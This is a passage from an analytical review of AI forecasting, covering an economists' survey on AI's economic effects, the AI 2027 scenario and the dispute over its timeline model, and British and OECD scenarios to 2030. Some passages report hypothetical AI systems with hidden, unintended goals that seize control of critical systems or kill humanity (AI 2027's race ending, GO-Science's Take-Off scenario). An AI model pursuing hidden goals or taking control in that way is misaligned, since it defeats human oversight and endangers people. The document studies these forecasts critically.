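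This does not establish that short-term skill is irrelevant. The test used 38 questions, only some of them about AI, and mostly covered three years or less. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What economists expect

A forecast of economic growth combines a guess about AI with a guess about how AI affects the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper also issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited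 economists and AI experts completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, whom the researchers had hoped to include. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region, which made little difference.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people can today:

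- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

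On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. They then forecast the economy without assuming any scenario, and again assuming each one. The table gives median forecasts for 2050, except that growth is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049:

| Measure (United States) | Latest figure | Economists, no scenario assumed | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
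| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, but still expected growth to stay near 2.5%, because they gave the rapid scenario little weight and thought that even this scenario would add less than a percentage point to growth at first. For 2025 to 2029, they expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these figures by the probability they gave each scenario yields 2.5%, the same as their unconditional forecast.

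Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason. Electrification and the personal computer took decades to show up in productivity figures. Others mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These arguments justify caution about 2030 better than about 2050, because by 2050 companies would have had twenty years to adopt AI that could already do most jobs in 2030. Even for 2050, no group's median forecast came near the annual growth of around 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data shown in the survey.

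The forecasts are still large by normal standards. At the growth rates economists forecast under rapid AI progress, the economy of 2050 would be about 25% bigger than under their unconditional forecast. The share of adults in the labour force would fall by seven percentage points from 62% in February 2026. In the slow scenario, economists expected it to fall by 2.8 points, mostly for reasons such as ageing. The 4.2-point difference, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs. They warn that this figure does not isolate the effect of AI, because a world with rapid AI progress may also differ in other ways.

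Economists nonetheless expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario. The two forecasts are compatible because people count as unemployed in official figures only if they are looking for work.

The groups differed more about policy than about the economy. Retraining had the most support among economists, at 72%, and the RAND panel of 1964 had also rated it highly. Only 14% of economists supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wanted one, compared with 57% of the public.

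### Pace or effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and divided up the total variance. If *Y* is the outcome and *S* the scenario, then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*S*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*S*]).

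The first term is the average spread of outcomes within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' expected outcomes. Each term divides further into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists.

Economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario made up 79% of the variance in their forecasts of growth to 2030, and their uncertainty about which scenario would occur made up another 5%. Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario made up 16%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was made up only 0.3%. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about participation within a scenario made up 40% of the variance, and disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood made up 0.2%.

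Disagreement about the pace of progress had little effect on expected growth. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, this 13-point difference changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Economists differed more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the quartiles were 2.9% and 4.5%.

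The contrast may be less sharp than 16 to 0.3. Karger and colleagues had full distributions only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast, so they combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one. But economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress (the quartiles were 17% and 60%), and combining the scenarios counts the effect of that disagreement as disagreement about economics. The effect is probably modest, since multiplying the 43-point difference in probability by the 0.6-point gap in growth between the slow and moderate scenarios gives about 0.26 points.

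The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists might both expect moderate progress by 2030, while one expects machines to surpass people in 2033 and the other in 2070. Any resulting difference in their forecasts for 2050 would be counted as disagreement about AI's effects, even though it came from disagreement about its pace. Karger and colleagues also note that respondents may have imagined different machines when they read the same scenario, though the written reasons suggested broadly similar interpretations.

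LEAP provides some independent support for their conclusion. Its February 2026 respondents thought rapid progress was more likely than respondents to the economists' survey did, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### Why most conditional forecasts can't be scored

Conditional forecasts suit questions about long-run effects because a government may need to prepare for rapid AI progress even if it is unlikely, and an unconditional forecast gives that scenario little weight. When asked about it separately, economists were much less certain about a world with very capable AI. Their pooled forecast for that world gave about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Conditional forecasts also let people who disagree about AI find out whether they also disagree about economics, and let organisers check whether someone's answers are consistent.

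At most one of the three scenarios will happen. If progress is moderate, nobody will learn what growth would have been with rapid progress, so the economists' forecasts for that case can't be tested. By their own average estimate, there is an 86% chance that the rapid-progress forecasts will be untestable. LEAP's dates for AGI have the same problem on a smaller scale, because if the panel never agrees that AGI exists, there will be no arrival date to compare them with.

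Someone would have to judge whether the rapid scenario had come about, and software, robotics and research may progress at different speeds. The forecasts could then be compared with only one American economy, and the figures for the late 2040s will not appear until around 2050. The difference between the scenarios, which matters most for estimating the effect of AI, will remain unobservable. Because these problems make it hard to pay people for accuracy, Karger and colleagues instead offered prizes for the best written reasons.

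The forecasts for 2030 will be testable soon, but an ordinary recession or boom could easily hide the difference in growth that economists expect between the slow and rapid scenarios. Their median forecasts for the two scenarios are 1.3 percentage points apart, while the standard deviation of their pooled unconditional forecast is 1.5 points.

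## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

The economists in that survey reacted to three levels of AI capability and did not have to explain how the world would reach them. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes one way this could happen, month by month to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander, who also graded the 2016 survey of AI researchers, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

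In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. Its models can do all its coding by March 2027, outperform its researchers by August and surpass people at every cognitive task by December. Chinese spies steal one model, and a later one turns out to have goals that nobody intended. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues in order to stay ahead of China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses, builds safer models and keeps control of them.

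The team wrote a first draft one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded it and started again. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The team finished the race ending first and added the other to also show a more hopeful outcome, so readers can't infer that the two are equally likely.

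Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In it he predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. AI 2027 acknowledges that the earlier scenario also got many things wrong. The correct predictions are a reason to take AI 2027 seriously, but one earlier scenario is a short record.

### Which parts are forecasts

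Many of the scenario's statements about 2025 and 2026 are ordinary forecasts. For example, it predicts that AI will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025. The authors based this part largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and consider it much better grounded than the part about later years.

The scenario's dates in 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. During that year, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to being better than people at everything. AI 2027 considers it plausible that this progress could happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

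Other details, such as the theft of a model in February 2027 or a protest by 10,000 people in Washington, are illustrations. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. Adding details quickly makes a story less likely. If a story contains ten developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

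The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (their mode), but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's dates when they began writing. According to a comment in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, it had moved to 2028 by publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything.

### The model behind the date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder". A company reaches this point when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

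The simpler of its two methods extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, known as the task time horizon. It works as follows:

1. Start with the best public model of March 2025, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was six weeks.
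3. Let the horizon double every 4.5 months at first. Lifland gave a 45% chance that this rate would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more.
4. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with smaller gains on the way. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and computing power for the rest.

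A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the forecasters' ranges.

With Lifland's central values and a working year of 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months in total and end in spring 2031. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months and end in spring 2028. Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027, so the early date seems to have relied heavily on the last step, AI accelerating its own development.

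The other method, which Lifland trusted more, starts with the date at which AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for the gaps between that test and real work, such as large codebases, vague instructions and several projects at once. Lifland's central guesses for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method, and their guesses add up to about 75. The median dates for a superhuman coder were:

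| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After considering other factors | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch's account, *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. The table supports this, since Lifland pushed his own date back two years when he considered factors outside the model. His final 80% range ran from 2026 to after 2050.

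### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer called titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model, mainly of the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4.5, 4.05, 3.645 months and so on, which adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, even if AI systems could only manage one-second tasks in March 2025.

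The critic also showed that METR's data, about eleven points, could barely distinguish between very different forecasts. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted the points almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, even though Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores.

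The model's makers paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, including a widely shared graph whose curve did not represent the model's typical output. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought some acceleration plausible, because someone who can manage a very long project needs few new skills to manage one twice as long. They also defended using judgement to adjust a fitted curve. Their later *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejected most of the criticisms.

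The critic seems right about what kind of evidence the model provides. The argument about long projects supports some acceleration but not a rate of 10%, and the estimates for the gaps are mostly guesses. The simulation makes the forecasters' opinions explicit and works out their consequences, but it is hardly independent support for them. A commenter in *Comments on AI 2027* added that people usually discover new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed.

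*The practical value of flawed models* replies that extreme uncertainty is itself a reason to see a real chance of artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes, and that most people are doing almost nothing about it. This is a good argument for preparing, but it gives no reason to expect artificial general intelligence in 2027 rather than 2035.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after another reader's comments. His medians from the two methods moved to February 2029 and March 2030, mainly because he accounted better for diminishing returns to research. The team later found a coding error that had made one median about nine months too early.

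### How the authors graded 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track.

A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. When a quantity reaches the predicted level late, the pace is the time the scenario allowed divided by the time it took. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, which gives a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33. Its valuation usually changes only with a share sale, so a sale at $500 billion in August would have raised the pace to 0.5.

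OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion, while participants in a separate forecasting survey underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the scenario's 85%.

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Treating the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the authors thought should not count so heavily. They chose the method that gave the lower score, which is some reassurance about self-grading. Averages within a category can also mislead. On the website Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a score of 80% for revenue combined revenue ahead of the scenario with a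 valuation behind it.

The score for time horizons still depended on the grader's choice of baseline. Growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, but a strict grader would use the second because the graph was what readers saw.

The low score for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, has a different problem. After AI 2027 was published, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of where uplift had started. By late 2025, uplift was roughly at the level the project had originally estimated for the start of the year. Much of the apparent shortfall therefore came from overestimating the starting level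 rather than the speed of change.

The qualitative grades are weaker evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* admits that the scenario's description of how companies train models was already true when it was published. It also finds that the race between American companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine. The scenario's ending depends on whether a model has the intended goals, and one reader objected on the forum LessWrong that nobody can grade claims about this until something goes wrong.

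An independent grader would also need a baseline, because a forecaster who only extended the trends of early 2025 might have done as well. Without one, the 65% figure doesn't show what the war games and the story added.

### The moving median

During 2025, the AI 2027 authors moved their forecasts to later dates. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Several newspapers reported a large delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these reports contained substantial errors. Some had compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median. For Lifland, this would suggest a delay of several years, although his original median was 2030. In the LessWrong version, the authors accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians prominently.

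The pace figure also gives new dates for the scenario's final surge, which begins 21 months after publication and ends at 32 months. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 49 months, so the surge would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors put it later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70–90%. By the simple calculation, the surge would begin between about March and October 2027, though the expected slowdown in growth still suggests later dates. The update also changed the method for forecasting the automation of coding to a weighted combination of three approaches, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. This was partly because the forecasters were less uncertain about how much uplift would amount to full automation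 than about what time horizon full automation would require.

These newer forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical question from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score if AI capabilities arrive later than predicted, since any regulation or voluntary pause could explain the delay.

### How far time horizons can be measured

Measured progress so far fits both a constant doubling time of 3.9 months and Lifland's accelerating curve, so it doesn't show which is right. The time horizon rose from 15 minutes in March 2025 to the 3.1 hours that METR reported for Mythos in May 2026, or about 3.6 doublings in 14 months. This comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. Without counting AI's help with research, the horizon would reach ten working years in mid-2030 at the constant rate and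 in spring 2028 on the accelerating curve.

Better data may not come soon. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Horizons at 80% are about five times shorter, so the corresponding limit is roughly three hours, which Mythos had already reached. Nearly 13 of the 16 doublings to Lifland's threshold are above that limit. METR would need much longer tasks to measure horizons that long, and skilled people would have to spend weeks or months on each task.

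This also affects the next grading. A model run at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the authors' newer model, adjusted to the same speed, gives about a year. METR's current tasks could not confirm either figure. Even a reliable measurement would not show how well success on clearly specified tasks carries over to research, where people must first decide what is worth doing.

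### What a dated story adds to a survey

Scenario writers have to make their beliefs consistent. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave forecasts for time horizons in 2026 and 2030 that are hard to reconcile, whereas a scenario writer has to fit both years into one path and work out what it implies for revenue, chips and governments. A scenario's dates and quantities also let readers find errors within months. But a scenario by a handful of people with similar views doesn't show how widely opinion varies, as a survey does.

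A vivid story can also make its events seem more likely than they are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a break. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the combination cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect the break, and the events of each month in *AI 2027* similarly give readers a reason to expect those of the next.

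Nobody has measured how much *AI 2027* shifted its readers' probabilities. Judging by the newspaper reports, many people seem to have taken 2027 as a firm prediction, even though the authors stated in a footnote on the front page that their medians were later. In November 2025 the authors added a more prominent note that they did not know when the AI it describes would arrive. Printing a probability beside each major event would have made this uncertainty clear from the start, though it would probably have weakened the story.

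## Government scenarios for AI to 2030

The British government has also written scenarios for the future of AI, five in all, and gave none of them a probability. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, started work on them in 2023, when it needed material for an international AI Safety Summit that November. In a paper on the risks of advanced AI, GO-Science thanked more than 50 experts for their help, "often with unreasonable deadlines". It dated the full scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), January 2024 but did not publish them until April 2025. It replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) in June 2026.

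### From 32 combinations to five stories

Scenario planners usually build their scenarios from two important but uncertain forces. In 2023 GO-Science chose five, which it called "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one it described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations.

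To shorten the list, GO-Science checked each extreme against every extreme of the other four uncertainties, a total of 40 pairs. If two extremes couldn't plausibly occur together, it removed all eight combinations that contained both. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and GO-Science wrote a story for each. It consulted more than 70 experts in all.

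The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so the number in which something happens does not show how likely it is. GO-Science sometimes overlooks this, as when its 2026 findings include rapid and extensive adoption of AI "in most futures", meaning most of the handful of scenarios selected.

GO-Science puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work. It argues that under deep uncertainty even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve the uncertainty. This is reasonable for the scenarios as whole stories, since a story with so many parts is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But GO-Science also expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030. In one of its scenarios they don't, so it must have judged that scenario less likely than the others. Several of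 its findings are therefore forecasts without numbers, which readers can check in 2030.

The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. GO-Science deliberately excluded largely favourable futures from the first set too. It then paid a research company to discuss the five scenarios with members of the public, who found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities and put safety first. These may be the public's views, but people who had just read five troubling scenarios were likely to respond this way.

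### What became of the first set

The first scenarios are now old enough to compare with events, at least roughly:

| Scenario of 2023 | The story | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful but erratic open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents | Chinese companies lead in models that anyone can download, but the strongest models remain closed |
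| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' specialised systems start to replace workers, and the public objects | Hiring has slowed for entry-level jobs exposed to AI, but there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems circulate, along with tools built for malicious use | In 2025 Anthropic reported a Chinese spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work |
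| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Very general systems spread fast, and one may be too general to evaluate fully | METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than many expected, and investors look elsewhere | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |

The last scenario has fared worst. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still slow before 2030, but GO-Science now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint". The second scenario was wrong to expect specialised systems, because the AI that worries office workers is general. The expectation that a few companies would dominate the most advanced AI for several years still holds.

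Parts of four scenarios have come about, which fits GO-Science's warning that the real future would mix them. But this is an easy test to pass, because scenarios built from the extremes of five important questions will nearly always include something that resembles what happens.

GO-Science gives several reasons for its update, including AI agents that work through long tasks with little help, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a shift in American policy from safety towards growth. None of the five summaries mentions such a policy shift, so a planner using them in 2023 might have missed it. However, global cooperation scores 3 or lower on a scale from 1 to 5 in all five, so the planner would not have relied on international agreement.

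### The second set

For the update, GO-Science made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. It held workshops with 13 departments and public bodies and took advice from 16 outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. It did not start again from all the possible combinations. Instead, it revised the old stories, merged two of them and added a more hopeful one:

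- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little autonomy and it adds little to economic growth.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows here too, while models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best closed ones. Businesses get cheap AI, and so do criminals and hostile states.
- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved and many new jobs appear. The economy booms, and allied countries agree on safety standards.
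- **Transformation Economy:** AI of the same ability replaces workers instead. British unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and much of the profit goes abroad.
- **Take-Off:** From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most advanced one has hidden goals, and it controls critical systems because countries racing each other ignored the warnings.

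The stories come with these scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores are labels more than measurements. GO-Science gives Slow Burn 3 for access in the scenario's narrative but 2 in the comparison with its first set of scenarios. It also reset the scale, so that a capability score of 1 now means AI substantially better than that of 2026. Open Frontier scores lower for capability than its predecessor, the "Wild West", which scored 3, but because the scale changed, this doesn't mean that GO-Science now imagines weaker AI.

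No scenario in the table combines highly capable AI with low use. The first set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. GO-Science now generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, though it admits that this could be wrong. Its own evidence gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In 2026 only about a quarter of British firms used AI, and within those firms fewer than a third of employees did. A government might well face powerful AI that most of the economy has hardly adopted.

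The other missing combination is very capable AI that stays under control. In Take-Off the strongest AI is also the least secure, whereas Knife's Edge had scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. A department that tests a policy against Take-Off and sees it fail can't tell whether the AI's capability or its hidden goals caused the failure, and the two might need quite different remedies.

The middle scenarios supposedly describe a continuation of current trends, in which AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A rough calculation supports that description only for the slower of two possible trends. February's figure of 12 hours at 50% reliability falls to about 2.4 hours at 80%. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would then take about six doublings. AI would get there in the second half of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, the average from 2019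 to 2025, but in early 2028 at the more recent pace of about four months. GO-Science says that it did not simply extrapolate this measure, which covers software better than messier work. Still, an official who reads "progress continues" should know that the recent trend points to an earlier date.

Few events have tested the new scenarios since June. The most relevant may have come in September, when OpenAI shared a solution to a Millennium Problem. In the two slow scenarios, AI is still poor at producing novel insights in 2030. GO-Science lists mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts only in its middle scenarios. If the proof holds up and the AI supplied the main ideas, the slow scenarios already underestimate AI in mathematics. They could still be right about negotiation, strategy and other work where nobody can check an answer automatically.

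### One question instead of six

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, chose a simpler design. Its February 2026 paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows down, continues at its present pace or accelerates. The OECD based them on expert views and its own AI Capability Indicators, scales that compare AI with human abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects.

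The four OECD scenarios differ on a single scale, AI capability, so an assessor in 2030 should be able to say which came closest. That will be harder with the British GO-Science scenarios, because the world could match one on jobs and another on security. The OECD also includes a scenario in which progress stalls. GO-Science does not, since its lowest score for capability still assumes substantial improvement. But a scenario about capability tells a finance ministry little about tax revenue. The OECD web page for the paper, titled *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing impacts, so readers must do most of that analysis themselves.

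The British and OECD scenarios are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's first author, is also on GO-Science's list of outside experts. Both sets of scenarios present anything from a marked slowdown to rapid acceleration as plausible, but because of this link, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### What forecasters leave out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed current methods of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, which had published Gordon and Helmer's study in 1964. They distinguished three events: a capability first exists, organisations put it into widely used products, and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. They found that most methods forecast the first event and fewer forecast the second or third.

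A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because a new technology can take decades to pay off. Electrification, which economists cite as a case of slow adoption, took two to four decades to pay off across American factories, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Sarma and colleagues rated growth in computing power and investment as robust signals, and forecasts of specific dates or economic effects as weak ones.

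They wrongly describe the AI Impacts question about the full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question asks when full automation will be *feasible*, so even this forecast concerns capability, and correcting the mistake strengthens their case.

The diagnosis is plausible, but Sarma and colleagues based it on judgement rather than a count, and they did not carry out a systematic review. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers checked it and corrected errors, including references to nonexistent papers. Despite the paper's title, they concentrated on quantitative methods and so did not assess how well scenarios work.

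The British scenarios partly fill the gap by covering adoption and employment, but GO-Science had to base its adoption rates on earlier technologies. In Slow Burn AI spreads like electricity, in Open Frontier like the internet and in Augmented Growth like smartphones. These comparisons make the scenarios easier to picture but give no reason to expect one rate over another.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

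GO-Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. The only detailed example it gives is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to find weaknesses in its plans. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended them further into the future and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

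The department chose three scenarios and set aside the two in which progress slows. This in effect gave those two no weight, but because the scenarios had no probabilities, the department did not have to defend that choice as a forecast. A health service that trains fewer staff because it expects capable AI would be short of staff if the AI came late. GO-Science describes the exercise in detail but does not name any decision that changed as a result.

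There is some experimental evidence that scenarios affect people's choices. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with a very uncertain future. One group used a computer tool that presented scenarios, and the other used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the range of futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases. This is close to what GO-Science hopes for, although a cautious choice is only better if the bad futures are likely enough or harmful enough to justify doing less well in the others.

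*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment in which scenario planning made graduate management students less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses. The result may not carry over to government, because students working on a set exercise have no budgets to defend or ministers to persuade.

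Scenarios can also do harm by making too many futures seem likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan came to find so many of them plausible that the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios, which hides this error but doesn't prevent it. Officials who have spent a day on five vivid scenarios may still leave thinking all of them likelier than before.

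Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum (2018) rated how well multinational firms were preparing for the future in 2008 and compared those ratings with the firms' results seven years later. The well-prepared firms were about a third more profitable than average. However, good management may explain both the preparation and the profits, and the study covered foresight in general, not just scenarios.

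There is little evidence on how useful AI scenarios are to governments. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A scenario's assumptions can therefore change the advice people give, but nobody knows whether the advice improved. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They also admit that AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that none of them led to dramatic changes in policy.

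GO-Science could test its scenarios fairly cheaply, because it already offers to help departments apply them. It could ask every interested team to write down its plan, then choose at random which teams get a workshop immediately and which wait six months. Reviewers who did not know which teams had attended could compare the revised plans. This would show whether the scenarios lead officials to change their plans, though not which plans will work in 2030.

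## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

The nine exercises asked such different questions that no single score fits them all:

| Exercise | Question asked | Participants | Horizon | What can be scored | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Delphi, 1964 | When will breakthroughs happen? | 82 experts | 10–50 years | Dated developments | Many capabilities came decades late |
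| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | What will 2000 be like? | 2 authors | 33 years | 100 innovations | About 45% accurate |
| Japanese surveys, from 1971 | When will each topic come about? | 2,482 in the first, over 4,700 in the latest | About 30 years | Thousands of topics | 64–84% at least partly realised, 10–28% fully |
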